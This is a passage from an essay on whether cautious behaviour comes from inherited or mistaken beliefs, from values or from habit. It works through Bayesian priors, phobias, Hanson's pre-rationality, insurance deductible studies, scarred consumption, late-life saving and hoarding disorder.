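Suppose the pessimistic household inherited its belief that the yearly chance of a shortage is 0.15. How long the belief lasts depends on its weight, meaning how many years of experience the household treats it as worth. With a weight of 100, the household reasons as if it had already seen 15 shortages in 100 years. If the weight is *W*, and the household then lives through *n* years with *k* shortages, its new estimate is

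$$\frac{0.15\,W+k}{W+n}$$

It stops storing when this falls below 0.1, which happens once *n* is greater than 0.5*W* + 10*k*. With no shortages, that takes more than 50 years if the weight is 100 and more than 5 years if it is 10. Each shortage adds ten years.

Since the true chance is 0.02, the household will probably see about one shortage in the first 50 years, and a household with the heavier prior takes about 62 years on average to stop storing. It loses 8 units a year by storing, or about 500 in all. A household with the lighter prior loses about 50. Both households start with the same estimate and follow Bayes' rule exactly.

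A heavy prior isn't always a mistake. If the figure of 0.15 summarised a century of winters in the same valley, the household would be foolish to drop it after six good years. The prior can mislead if those winters happened somewhere else, but a household can allow for that possibility. Suppose it is 90% sure that its valley is like its ancestors', with a 0.15 chance of shortage each year, and leaves a 10% chance that the valley is a safe one where the figure is 0.02. Its overall estimate is then 0.137, only slightly below 0.15. But each good year is about 1.15 times as likely in the safe valley, and after 13 consecutive good years the estimate drops below 0.1. A household that gives the safe valley no chance will go on expecting shortages at a rate of 0.15 however many good years it sees.

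The weight of the prior also complicates the information test. Telling a household that the yearly chance of a shortage is 0.02 may not change its estimate if it thinks it has a century of evidence. If it sees 500 years of parish records containing 10 shortages, its estimate should fall to 25 in 600, or about 0.04, and it should stop storing. So an observer who wants to know whether a belief is behind the storing should present enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

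### Precautions that hide the evidence

All of this assumes that the household finds out each winter whether food ran short. But a household that lives off its own cellar might stay away from the market until spring. It would then never see whether the stalls were empty, and its estimate would stay at 0.15 for as long as it kept storing food.

A household that reasons well may still decide not to look. Take the one that gives the safe valley a 10% chance. By its own estimate, going without a store for one winter means an expected loss of 13.7 instead of the 10 it pays for storing, so the experiment costs 3.7. Suppose that a winter of buying at the market would settle which kind of valley it lives in. There is a 10% chance that the answer saves it 8 a year from then on, or 0.8 a year on average. The experiment is worth making if the household expects to stay at least five more winters, and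 otherwise it isn't. (It could also keep its store and ask a neighbour, which is free.)

Asking a neighbour doesn't help when people believe the precaution is what prevents the danger. Suppose a woman is afraid of dogs and carries a whistle that she believes will keep them away. A year without a bite teaches her almost nothing about whether dogs are dangerous, because she should expect no bites if they are dangerous and the whistle works, and also if they are harmless. Since the evidence is equally likely either way, her opinion of dogs should stay the same under Bayes' rule. To learn more, she would have to go out without the whistle, which seems reckless to her.

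### When the expectation colours the evidence

More disturbingly, the woman might meet plenty of friendly dogs without a whistle and become more afraid each time. People who have written about this call her expectation a trapped prior and give phobias as the clearest example.

The idea starts from perception. People who look at the grey disc just see a bump, without experiencing the shading and the assumption about the light separately. If the brain combines sensation and expectation in the same way when a frightened person meets a dog, she may see a vicious lunge where someone else would see a greeting, and have no separate record of what the dog did.

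Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a neighbour's dog is vicious, and it runs up and jumps at her. If friendly dogs are twice as likely to do this as vicious ones, her odds that the dog is vicious should fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or about 82%. She would still be right to think that the dog was probably attacking her. But suppose she remembers the event as an attack and then treats that attack as further evidence. If vicious dogs are five times as likely to attack as friendly ones, her odds rise to 22.5:1, or about 96%. The encounter should have made her less suspicious, but it made her more suspicious because she counted her original suspicion twice.

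So a trapped prior requires an error in updating, while a heavy prior or a hidden danger does not. Mixing expectation into experience isn't enough to trap a prior. Suppose she expects a fright of 8 out of 10, a calm dog on its own would give her a fright of 2, and her expectation makes up three quarters of what she feels. She then feels a fright of 6.5. If she expects 6.5 next time, she will feel about 5.4, and the fear will wear off, though more slowly than it should.

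Something has to push the experience back up, and panic could do it. If panic adds 2 whenever her fright would otherwise reach 6, she feels 8.5 and leaves more afraid than she arrived. Suppose she starts instead with a dog behind a fence, where she expects 5 and the dog alone would make her feel 1. She then feels 4, which is too low to trigger panic, and next time she expects less. On this account, therapists who treat phobias by exposure are right to start with something mild.

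Some research suggests that fear distorts how people take in evidence. When psychologists show people pictures of snakes or flowers and follow them with electric shocks at random, people who are afraid of snakes tend to overestimate how often a shock followed a snake. This bias in judging frequency is consistent with a trapped prior, but it doesn't show that repeated encounters with harmless snakes would make anyone more afraid.

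The success of exposure therapy counts against the stronger versions of the trapped-prior theory. The therapy helps most people with a specific phobia who complete it, often in one session of two or three hours. If encounters with a feared animal usually strengthened the fear, such intensive treatment should backfire far more than it does. The results can be explained at least as well by avoidance: people with phobias miss the evidence that would correct their expectations because they avoid what they fear, and therapy makes them stop avoiding it. The fear sometimes returns, especially in places unlike the clinic, which suggests that patients learn a new expectation for some settings and keep the old one for others. A trapped prior may still explain why a minority get worse, or why some people find exposure so unbearable that they leave.

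Some phobias also probably don't involve a false belief about the animal. Many people with phobias say they know the dog is harmless, and some would presumably bet on it. If a woman correctly puts the chance of a bite at 1 in 1,000 and crosses the road anyway, she has no mistaken estimate to correct. She may be avoiding the panic, which she predicts accurately.

### Can a genome contain an expectation of hard winters?

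Nobody has yet explained how a household could inherit the figure 0.15, and Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason to doubt that it could inherit anything like it. Programmers can't tell in advance where a trained network will store the concept of a tree, so they can't write code beforehand that checks whether the network is thinking about trees. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the same problem applies to genes. They build the brain before the person has learned what death is, and different brains probably store the concept in different places, so no gene can directly specify a circuit that makes someone afraid when they think about death.

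Turner argues that caring about others does not depend on a circuit that finds the concept of a person by its usual place in the brain. Such a circuit could work if concepts settled in roughly the same place in everybody, as the areas for seeing edges do. But the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. The circuit should therefore fail in them, yet they care about others as much as anyone.

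According to the argument, genes can use signals that arrive at predictable places, such as the cells of the retina. The light-from-above prior is consistent with this, because it concerns where brightness falls in an image. An innate expectation that food will run short about one winter in seven is harder to reconcile with it, because that expectation requires the concepts of food, winter and running short, all of which a household has to learn.

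Turner's readers suggested several ways around this. One pointed to imprinting. A simple circuit makes a newly hatched chick follow any large moving thing that stays near it, usually its mother, and the chick's learned idea of its mother forms around that thing. As one would expect from such a simple circuit, chicks can also imprint on a human or a glider. Another reader suggested that genes might encode a few compressed pictures of trees, which could be used once the brain has matured to identify the cell that responds to them most strongly. A third argued that circuits for hunger and fear evolved long before the cortex. In this view, the newer parts of the brain learn to predict those bodily signals, so genes can influence what a person thinks about food without having to locate the thought in the brain.

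Turner replied that the imprinting examples rely on direct sensory signals, which he had already allowed. He puts the chance that genes directly access several of the more interesting mental events at about 3%, though he has gone as high as 8%. Some of this dispute is over what "directly" means, as one of his critics complained. The replies explain how genes could make a household care about hunger or notice it quickly, but none explains how genes could set an expected frequency, which matters for judging the household.

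A household could more plausibly inherit a setting, such as how sharply a few hungry weeks raise its worry about food and how slowly the worry fades. A commenter under *The heritability of human values* guesses that the brain's inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. A setting like this one would fit in a few lines. It would act much like a heavy prior, but an observer could find it only by watching the household respond to hunger, because there would be no figure to discover beforehand. Turner's argument applies to inherited tastes as well as beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that selection could supply a love of full cellars more easily than an expectation of hard winters.

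An expectation that everyone shares can also be learned. One reader quotes a survey of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suspected that people acquire the illusion by growing up among square-cornered buildings. Similarly, if every household in a village expects a hard winter, they might all have learned to expect it from the same grandparents. Turner cites an older warning about calling behavior innate. The pecking of newly hatched chicks, once a standard example of instinct, may develop from movements they make inside the egg.

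### Is an agent at fault for a prior it inherited?

But suppose the household did inherit an expectation of 0.15 and has updated correctly ever since. Its expectation is miscalibrated, but it is less obvious that the household has done anything wrong.

Subjective Bayesians hold that rationality requires only that an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability and that the agent revise them by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. An agent that does both is coherent, and nobody can offer it a set of bets that it would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. They think the agent's starting probabilities, or prior, can't be criticized, because any argument against one prior would have to rely on another.

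Coherence protects the household only from guaranteed loss. A dealer who knows the true chance of a shortage can sell it tickets at 14 that pay 100 in a shortage, and make an average of 12 on each. Subjective Bayesians usually add that people with very different priors will end up close together as evidence accumulates. This is true when the evidence arrives and neither side has ruled out the truth, but it takes 62 years for the household with a heavy prior and could never happen for the one that never goes to the market.

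The economist Robin Hanson thinks that rationality requires more than coherence. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he imagines someone who is firmly convinced that fleas sing and then learns that experimenters altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Her beliefs might be perfectly coherent, but keeping the conviction would seem irrational. Hanson sees the same problem when someone is more optimistic than their sister only because of the genes they happened to inherit.

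To make this precise, he supposes that an agent can consider how it came by its prior as though it did not yet have one. It has a "pre-prior", written *q*, which covers both events in the world and the priors that nature might hand out to everybody. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s prior and *E* is any event, the pre-rationality condition says that

$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E)$$

In other words, the agent's prior should be the opinion it would reach from the pre-prior on learning which priors everyone had received.

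Suppose Ruth and her brother Tom live in the same valley and have read the same records. Ruth inherited a gene for pessimism that gave her a prior of 0.15 for a shortage. Tom didn't inherit it, and his prior is 0.02. The condition requires that, judged from before either sibling inherited their genes, the chance of a shortage is 0.15 if Ruth gets the gene and 0.02 if Tom gets it instead. But Ruth knows that genes are inherited independently of the weather, so the chance of a shortage must be the same in both cases. She therefore can't both satisfy the condition and accept ordinary genetics while her prior depends on whether she got the gene.

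Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who disagree about the size of the universe although they have the same data. For both to be pre-rational, each must think that his own prior would have favoured a small universe only in situations where a small universe was more likely, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it tracks his own. Such beliefs seem hard to justify. Hanson concludes that people who agree about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If he is right, this has large implications for ordinary arguments, because according to a literature he helped review in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, honest truth-seekers with a common prior should not knowingly disagree.

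An agent can be well calibrated and still fail the condition. Tom's 0.02 is exactly right, but he fails as badly as Ruth does because he would have believed 0.15 if his genetic inheritance had gone the other way. A prior that everyone shares may satisfy the condition, since Hanson allows that relying on the average attitude of the species may be consistent with it. This seems reasonable if people would have evolved to be more pessimistic in harsher surroundings, because their pessimism is then some evidence of how harsh those surroundings were. That evidence concerns their ancestors' winters, however, so a household that knows it has moved to a milder valley should discount it.

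### Wei Dai's robot

In *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's "Pre-Rationality"* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes a programmer who gives a robot one of two priors about a coin it will see tossed. The optimistic prior gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the pessimistic one gives it 0.4. The programmer chooses between them by tossing a different coin. The robot gets the optimistic prior and learns how it was chosen. Because the two coins are unrelated, the robot can't satisfy Hanson's pre-rationality condition. Dai asks what it should do next, and notes that Hanson doesn't say.

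In the comments, Hanson suggests that the robot should change its prior to match its pre-prior. Dai points out that this changes nothing, because an optimistic robot will naturally form an optimistic pre-prior, in which heads has a 0.6 chance whichever way the robot was programmed. It then concludes that its own prior of 0.6 is fine and that a robot with the other prior would have been mistaken. Ruth can reason the same way from 0.15, and Tom from 0.02. Both are at fault under the condition, but neither has a reason to change their estimate.

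Another commenter argues that the pre-rationality condition is too strict. In the commenter's example, Riana wins a kit for building an AI and sensibly programs it to believe that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the superstitious Sally had won the kit, her AI would have put the chance for her own tickets at 1 in 10. Riana's AI believes that Sally's would have been wrong. That sounds right, yet Riana's AI is not pre-rational. Hanson accepts this and says he mainly wanted to show that sensible people who all believe one another to be sensible can't agree to disagree.

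That seems like a large concession, but a difference between Riana's AI and Ruth might save the idea. Riana chose 1 in 1,000 because she knew how the lottery worked, so the process that produced her AI's belief responded to the facts, unlike the process that produced Ruth's. A weaker condition would require only that an agent's actual prior came from a process that responded to the truth, regardless of what the agent might have believed if somebody else had made it.

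In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* (2009), Dai raises a difficulty that bears more directly on the households. If Ruth should treat her prior as an accident of nature, it seems she should treat her values the same way, since the averse household may have inherited its dread of shortages by the same genetic chance. Dai thinks that treating values this way would give everyone the same utility function, which he regards as close to a refutation. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person and can reasonably change with the person.

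The reply is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on something that choices don't reveal, as Hanson notes. An observer who describes Ruth as thinking a shortage is likely would count her inherited gloom as a defect, while one who describes her as dreading a shortage she knows is unlikely would count it as just her character. An observer would have to ask her what she expects, or run an information test, before applying Hanson's condition.

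Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, sides with Hanson's intuition but admits he has no idea how it should work. He thinks something is wrong with Dai's robot even though it breaks no law of probability. If two people discover that they differ only by genetic chance, he finds it reasonable for them to average their beliefs but not their values. His most useful example is a robot whose beliefs cosmic rays occasionally alter. A good designer would let it repair itself when it finds evidence of a hit, and learning about one's genes might be a similar occasion for repair.

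Ruth could make such a repair by changing the weight of her prior. Suppose its weight is 100 and she has lived through 20 winters without a shortage. Her estimate is 15 in 120, or 0.125, so she stores. If she now learns that her 15 imaginary shortages came from a shuffle of genes, she has no good reason to go on treating them as evidence from 100 winters. At a weight of 10, her estimate would be 1.5 in 30, or 0.05, and she would stop storing. The laws of probability don't require her to choose 10, and a subjective Bayesian could say that she has only adopted another prior. But she would need some reason to keep the weight at 100, and her only reason had been that the prior felt like experience.

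One of Demski's commenters sensibly adds that learning you have a gene for optimism is like finding in a calibration exercise that your estimates run too high. If you have already done the exercise and corrected for the result, learning about the gene gives you no new information. If Ruth compared her forecasts with the parish records years ago and lowered her estimate to 0.04, she can keep that estimate when she learns about the gene.

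## Households that over-insure and under-spend

Ruth could check her forecasts against the parish records. Insurance companies keep much better records, which show what each customer bought, what else was on offer and at what price, and how often similar customers make claims. Economists can use them to compare the risks that households face with the risks they seem to act on.

A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest. A lower deductible means a higher premium. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that first insured both their cars and their homes with one large company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose separate deductibles for collisions, for other car losses such as theft or hail damage ("comprehensive" cover), and for the home. The economists used more than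 a million yearly records for cars and more than a million for homes to estimate each household's chance of making a claim.

Many of these households paid a lot to avoid small losses. The average chance of a comprehensive claim was 2.1% a year, so lowering the deductible from 500 dollars to 250 saved a typical household about 5 dollars a year but added an average of 30 dollars to the premium. More than half of the households still chose a deductible of 250 dollars or less.

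### Acting as if 2% were 8%

Economists usually explain insurance by saying that large losses hurt disproportionately. If losing 1,000 dollars is more than twice as bad as losing 500, insurance can be worth more than it saves on average. But a household might also act on an exaggerated probability. Barseghyan and colleagues allow for both. If μ is the chance of a claim, *w* the household's wealth and *p<sub>d</sub>* the premium for a deductible of *d*, then the household chooses the deductible with the highest value of

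$$U(d)=(1-\Omega(\mu))\,u(w-p_d)+\Omega(\mu)\,u(w-p_d-d)$$

The curve of *u* captures how much worse large losses are. The function Ω turns the real chance of a claim, μ, into the chance the household acts on. If Ω(μ) equals μ, the household maximises expected utility with an accurate belief.

Telling these explanations apart requires a choice among at least three deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim will pay up to 50 dollars to lower its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500. It may mind every lost dollar equally but act as if the chance were 10%, since 10% of 500 is 50. Or it may act on the true 5% and especially mind large losses. In the first case, it will pay another 25 dollars to go from 500 to 250. In the second, it will pay only 18.61 dollars, because it has already avoided the largest losses.

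From choices like these, Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that households act on a chance of 8.3% when the real chance is 2%, 11.1% when it is 5%, and 15.6% when it is 10%. They also calculate how much a household would pay to lower its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500, if the policy with the higher deductible cost 200 dollars:

| Real chance of a claim | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving from the lower deductible | 10.00 | 25.00 | 50.00 |
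| Would pay, with the estimated dislike of large losses only | 14.12 | 34.80 | 68.03 |
| Would pay, with the distorted probability only | 41.73 | 55.60 | 77.95 |
| Would pay, with both | 57.20 | 75.28 | 103.51 |

For rare losses, the distorted probability matters much more than the dislike of large losses. If we assume that households act on the real probabilities, we need an implausibly strong dislike of losses to explain their choices. A dislike that strong, applied to bets of every size, would make a household refuse a coin toss that could lose it $54, however much it could win. If we include the distortion, the household would refuse regardless of the possible gain only once the possible loss reached about $1,080.

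The data are also evidence against some explanations based on how losses feel. One theory is that losses hurt more when people expected to avoid them. This implies Ω(μ) = μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ measures the extra hurt. For people to treat a 2% risk as 8.3%, Λ must be about 3.2, but they would then treat a 10% risk as 39%, far above the estimate of 15.6%. A theory based on disappointment fails in much the same way.

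A household might also know about a risk that the insurer doesn't, such as a dying tree above its parking spot. Barseghyan and colleagues still found a similar distortion when they allowed for hidden differences in risk.

### Do the households misjudge the risk?

A household that acts as if a 2% chance were 8% may believe that the chance is 8%, like the pessimistic household. Or it may know that the chance is 2% and give it extra weight, like the cautious agents in Price and Jones's theory. Economists call the second case probability weighting. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from the deductible choices, because both produce the same Ω.

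Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that the distinction doesn't matter for predicting simple choices like these, but the case for educating households about risk is much stronger if they misjudge it. Suppose the lower deductible costs an extra 40 dollars and the household minds every lost dollar equally. If it believes the chance of a claim is 8.3%, it will pay, because it expects to save 41.50 dollars. Once it learns that the chance is 2%, it will pay no more than 10 dollars, so it turns down the lower deductible and ends up 30 dollars a year better off on average. A household that already knew the chance would learn nothing new and would keep paying.

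The case for leaving that second household alone depends on whether its extra weight counts as a preference. It seems closer to a preference than to a belief, since the household would give the right figure if asked and might stand by its choice after thinking about it. Someone who considers expected utility the only rational way to choose would call the extra weight a mistake. But information about car theft won't correct it, because the household already knows how often cars get stolen.

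Laboratory experiments provide much evidence that people weight probabilities even when the experimenter has just told them what they are. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues similarly attribute the choices they studied to preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or limited financial knowledge. Weighting is therefore a plausible explanation for the insurance choices. But nobody had told the insured households their chances of a claim, so they could also have misjudged the risk.

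There is a hint that some households misjudged their chances of making a claim. When the model allowed households to differ in the chances they acted on, the unexplained differences were much larger for comprehensive cover, where claims are rarest, than for collision or home cover. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that people may have more accurate beliefs about events that happen more often.

Another approach is to study people's choices from carefully designed menus of insurance plans. Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) say in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* that these choices can separate how much people dislike risk from how much risk they face, without assuming that their beliefs are accurate. This would help an economist without claims records. But here too, a household that gives extra weight to a known risk would presumably often make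 the same choices as one that overestimates it.

### Why equal deductibles might reveal probability weighting

A companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), proposes a way to tell the two apart. In the usual theory of probability weighting, as in Price and Jones's version, the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes, whereas a mistaken belief about car theft doesn't depend on what else might go wrong. So the method uses choices with more than two outcomes, where the household's decision affects which outcome is worst.

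Suppose a household has a 5% chance of damage to its car and a 5% chance of damage to its home, and ignores the possibility that both happen. If it weights probabilities by the companion paper's curve, which comes from the insurance data, it weights the worse loss as if it had an 11.4% chance and the milder loss as if it had only a 4% chance.

This gives the household a reason to choose equal deductibles. If both are 500 dollars and the household raises the car's deductible by a dollar, damage to the car becomes the worse loss, so the extra dollar counts at 11.4%. If it lowers the car's deductible by a dollar, damage to the car becomes the milder loss, and the dollar saved counts at only 4%. The household will leave the deductibles equal as long as a dollar of deductible changes the premium by between 4 and 11.4 cents. A household that wrongly believed each chance was 11.4% would count the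 dollar at 11.4% in both cases, so it would have no special reason to keep the deductibles equal.

Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 households that weighted probabilities and 5,000 that misjudged them. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 in the first group but only 0.05 in the second. They then searched for the mistaken beliefs that best reproduced the first group's choices, but even these produced a correlation of only 0.03.

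This test is clever, but simulated households behave as the model specifies. It would work on real households only if they considered both deductibles together. The main study assumes that they consider each one separately, which the economists think is plausible. If so, a household could weight probabilities without preferring equal deductibles.

Real households might also choose equal deductibles out of habit. The most common deductible was $500 for all three kinds of cover, and some households may choose it for everything, much as the rule-following household fills its cellar every autumn. Such a habit would look like probability weighting in the companion paper's test.

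A habit of choosing the 500-dollar deductible could also inflate the distortion in the main study. At the average prices for comprehensive cover, someone who minds every lost dollar equally should choose a 500-dollar deductible over a 1,000-dollar one only if the chance of a claim is above 4.6%, and over a 250-dollar one only if it is below 12%. So a household that always takes 500 will seem to act on a probability at least twice the real 2.1%, even if it has never thought about the probability. The model allows for a good deal of random error (in its simulations, households made the same choice with and without the error only about half the time), but a habit of choosing 500 dollars isn't random.

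### People who spend less after living through high unemployment

Economists can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people what they expect. Malmendier and Shen (2024), in *Scarred Consumption*, studied people who had lived through times of high unemployment. Years later, they were still pessimistic about their finances and spent significantly less than others, even after the economists allowed for income, employment and other influences on spending. Their frugality also made them wealthier. Shopping records show that they were particularly likely to use coupons and to buy cheaper or discounted products.

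Malmendier and Shen (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, report that people's past experiences were unrelated to their actual future income. This is evidence against the view that the households were right to be pessimistic because a bad labour market can damage a career for years. If people with good and bad experiences go on to earn the same, but one group expects to do worse than the other, at least one group is miscalibrated. It could be the more optimistic group, since people who have known only good times may expect too much.

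Malmendier and Shen think people learn mainly from their own experience. Suppose unemployment has been 5% throughout a young worker's 10 years of experience and an older worker's 40 years. If it then rises to 10% for a year, the average rate the young worker has experienced rises to about 5.5%, and the older worker's to only 5.1%. A recession should therefore affect young people's spending more, which is what Malmendier and Shen found. In their model of saving over a lifetime, neither tight budgets alone nor lasting damage to people's incomes and jobs could reproduce the link between past unemployment and later spending.

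Even so, people could also spend less because their values have changed. Suppose a man earns 50,000 dollars this year and will earn the same next year unless he loses his job, in which case he will earn 20,000. With logarithmic utility and no interest, he should save about 1,700 dollars if he thinks the chance of losing his job is 5%, and about 5,300 if he thinks it is 20%. He should also save about 5,300 if he knows the chance is 5% but an extra dollar after losing his job is worth 2.6 times as much to him as logarithmic utility implies.

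But he would answer a question about his job differently. Malmendier and Shen found that past experiences predict what people say about future economic conditions in the long-running Michigan Survey of Consumers. This is good evidence that hard times change beliefs, but weaker evidence that beliefs account for all of the change in spending, because the same experience could also change tastes. A family that had to live cheaply for three years might come to enjoy finding bargains, or just keep clipping coupons.

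The same household's spending varied with its experiences, so the result isn't only due to thrifty people tending to live where unemployment is high. The effect was stronger on the young, as learning from experience predicts, but this could also be because people form most of their tastes when they are young.

Researchers could compare people who have the same expectations but different pasts. If those who lived through high unemployment still spent less, something other than their stated expectations would have to be responsible. A more direct test would be to show people what others with the same job and history went on to earn, then ask again what they expect and track what they spend. It might take a lot of evidence to change anyone's mind, because decades of personal experience can create strong prior beliefs.

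It is also unclear how far people act on the expectations they report. Someone who tells an interviewer that hard times are coming may be expressing a mood, and might still take out a mortgage. The shopping records and the Michigan answers come from separate surveys, so they show that people are more pessimistic and thriftier in hard times, but not that the most pessimistic shoppers are the thriftiest.

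### What older people are saving for

Many older people with savings spend them very slowly. In one study cited in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2020), the wealthiest fifth of a large sample of older Americans reported that their wealth kept rising until they were 85. Their bank balances don't show why, because the same dollar can pay for a nursing home, support an unexpectedly long life or be left as an inheritance.

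Ameriks and colleagues asked 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard, all aged 55 or over, to make hypothetical choices. They stated the odds so that the answers would reflect only what people value, the same basic idea behind Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries for Mr Smith.

In one question, the saver is 80 and has a 25% chance of needing help next year with basic activities such as washing, dressing and eating. She has $100,000 to divide between two plans. Plan C pays $4 for every dollar she puts in, only if she needs help. Plan D pays $1 for every dollar, only if she doesn't. She has no other money, can't rely on public care, and can't save or give away whatever is left at the end of the year. Insurance covers her hospital and doctors' bills.

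Given the risk aversion that Ameriks and colleagues estimate, a person who valued money the same whether or not she needed care should put about $21,000 into Plan C, which would leave her roughly $80,000 to spend either way. Most people put in between $30,000 and $50,000, which gave them $120,000 to $200,000 if they needed care but only $50,000 to $70,000 if they stayed well.

Ameriks and colleagues describe this preference with a state-dependent utility function. If *c* is spending in thousands of dollars, its worth is

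$$\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ in health},\qquad \frac{\theta^{-\gamma}(c+\kappa)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ in care}$$

They fit these functions jointly to the survey answers and people's actual wealth, and get a γ of 5.27, a θ of 0.67 and a κ of about −37. The negative κ means that people regard the first 37,000 dollars of spending as a bare necessity when they need care. Because θ is less than 1, they also value further spending more in care than in health. With these values, the saver puts about 35,000 dollars into Plan C and has 140,000 to spend if they need care or 65,000 if they are healthy.

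The method works only if people base their answers on the stated 25%. A woman whose mother and aunts all needed care might remember the figure correctly and still answer as though her own chance were higher. Ameriks and colleagues tested whether people understood the question, and the vast majority got almost all the test questions right, but people can understand a figure without accepting it.

Suppose she chose 140,000 dollars in care and 65,000 in health even though money was worth the same to her in both. With a γ of 5.27, she would have to act as though her chance of needing care were 93% instead of 25%. With a γ of 2, which means much less risk aversion, she would still have to act as though it were 54%. It is hard to believe that most people treated 25% that way, so disbelief or extra weight probably explains only part of their answers.

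Another question involves no probabilities. It asks people how they would divide $100,000 between their own spending and a bequest if they had one year to live and were certain to need care for all of it. Many kept almost everything for themselves, and many still left nothing when they had $200,000. This is strong evidence that they value having money for care, at least for care as they imagine it.

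A healthy person who has never needed help with washing has to predict what needing help would be like and how much money could improve it. *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, which uses similar survey questions, found that people value extra money significantly more if they will receive care at home than if they will be in a nursing home. Some of what looks like a value could therefore be a forecast about where they will receive care, and that forecast could be wrong.

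### The odds that savers act on in real life

Ameriks and colleagues simulated people from age 55 until death to measure how much these values contribute to saving, removing each motive separately and then both together. The average simulated person left $505,000 with both motives, $336,000 without any desire to leave a bequest, $302,000 without a special value for money in care, and $235,000 without either. Many of the bequests were therefore accidental, because people had saved for care or a long life and died before spending the money.

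The survey gave respondents a 25% chance to work with, but real savers act on whatever chance of illness or death they believe they face. The simulation uses chances that the economists estimated from the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, and assumes that savers know them. Ameriks and colleagues repeated their estimates with different degrees of patience and risk aversion, different medical costs and a stricter definition of needing care, among other changes, but none of these changes gives savers mistaken beliefs about their own chances.

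If savers overrate their chance of needing care, some of the saving that the simulation attributes to their values comes from a wrong belief. Fitting the model to the survey answers alone gives some idea of whether this is likely. When fitted this way, it predicted too little wealth for richer savers, but too much for those in the middle and especially for poorer ones. If everyone overrated the risk, we might expect it to predict too little for all of them. Richer and poorer savers might make different mistakes, but they also differ in many other ways that the model leaves out.

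Beliefs about one's own lifespan raise the same problem. Researchers ask people in surveys how likely they are to live to a particular age, then compare the answers with life tables or wait to see who survives. People in their fifties and sixties often underestimate their chance of reaching 75, which could lead them to save too little for retirement. People in their eighties often overestimate their chance of reaching 95, which could lead them to spend their savings too slowly.

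How long a retiree plans for can have a large effect on her spending. If a woman of 80 has 200,000 dollars and wants to spread it evenly until she is 90, she can spend 20,000 a year, ignoring interest. If she plans to reach 100, she can spend only 10,000. But spending 10,000 a year doesn't prove that she expects to reach 100. She may think it unlikely but find the prospect of being poor at 95 unbearable.

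The same ambiguity affects annuities, which pay people an income for as long as they live. Suppose a 65-year-old has an even chance of reaching 85, and a company offers him 10,000 dollars at that age if he is alive. Ignoring interest, a fair price is 5,000. He will offer only 3,500 if he thinks his chance is 35%, or if he knows it is 50% but values a dollar at age 85 as much as 70 cents now. Showing him a life table might change his mind if his belief is wrong, provided that the table applies to people like him. If he has smoked heavily for forty years, 35% may be a better estimate than the table's.

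Asking him how likely he is to live to a given age only partly helps to separate these explanations. Many people who answer 50% to questions like this mean that they don't know. He may also plan by a different figure from the one he states. For example, he might answer from a life table he once saw but plan around his father's age at death. An observer could check this by giving him new information about his health and seeing whether his answer and his spending change together.

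### When information helps and when insurance does

Suppose a woman keeps $140,000 in the bank in case she needs care next year. If she does so because she overestimates her chance of needing it, learning the correct probability may lead her to spend some of the money.

Even if she already knows the chance, she could be better off with insurance. Plan C would give her the same 140,000 dollars in care for a premium of 35,000, a fair price at a 25% chance. She could then spend the other 105,000 without giving up any protection. An adviser who respected her values would look for a policy like this before trying to change how she feels about care.

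Real policies are worse than Plan C, and few people buy them. Some economists have inferred that people don't value money much when they are ill. Ameriks and colleagues reply that people may value the money but dislike the policies, and they cite evidence of substantial unmet demand for good insurance among the same group of savers. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, had already proposed two ways to measure demand for a policy that lacks many of the usual flaws. The reply about disliking the policies is reasonable, but a person who wrongly thinks she will never need care will also go without insurance, and she does need information.

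Better insurance would also serve as a guarantee test of why people under-spend. If a woman has a policy she trusts to pay for any care she might want, and she still spends no more than before, the cost of care wasn't why she spent so little. An annuity she trusts would also remove the fear of outliving her money. If she keeps saving with both, she may want to leave money to heirs, or she may just like having money in the bank.

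## People who cannot discard possessions

A retired woman may save so many newspapers, jars and broken radios that she can no longer use her kitchen. Psychiatrists call this hoarding disorder. Like the households' full cellars, it could come from a wrong expectation about the future, an unusual value or a habit.

The American Psychiatric Association made hoarding a separate diagnosis in 2013, in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. To be diagnosed, a person must have persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever they are worth, because she feels a need to save them and finds discarding them distressing. The clutter must prevent normal use of the main living areas. The hoarding must also cause serious distress or impairment, which can include an unsafe home, and must not be better explained by another illness. *Understanding hoarding behaviours in the context of homelessness*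 (Zortea, Symington and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of people meet these criteria, and the rate seems to be similar for men and women.

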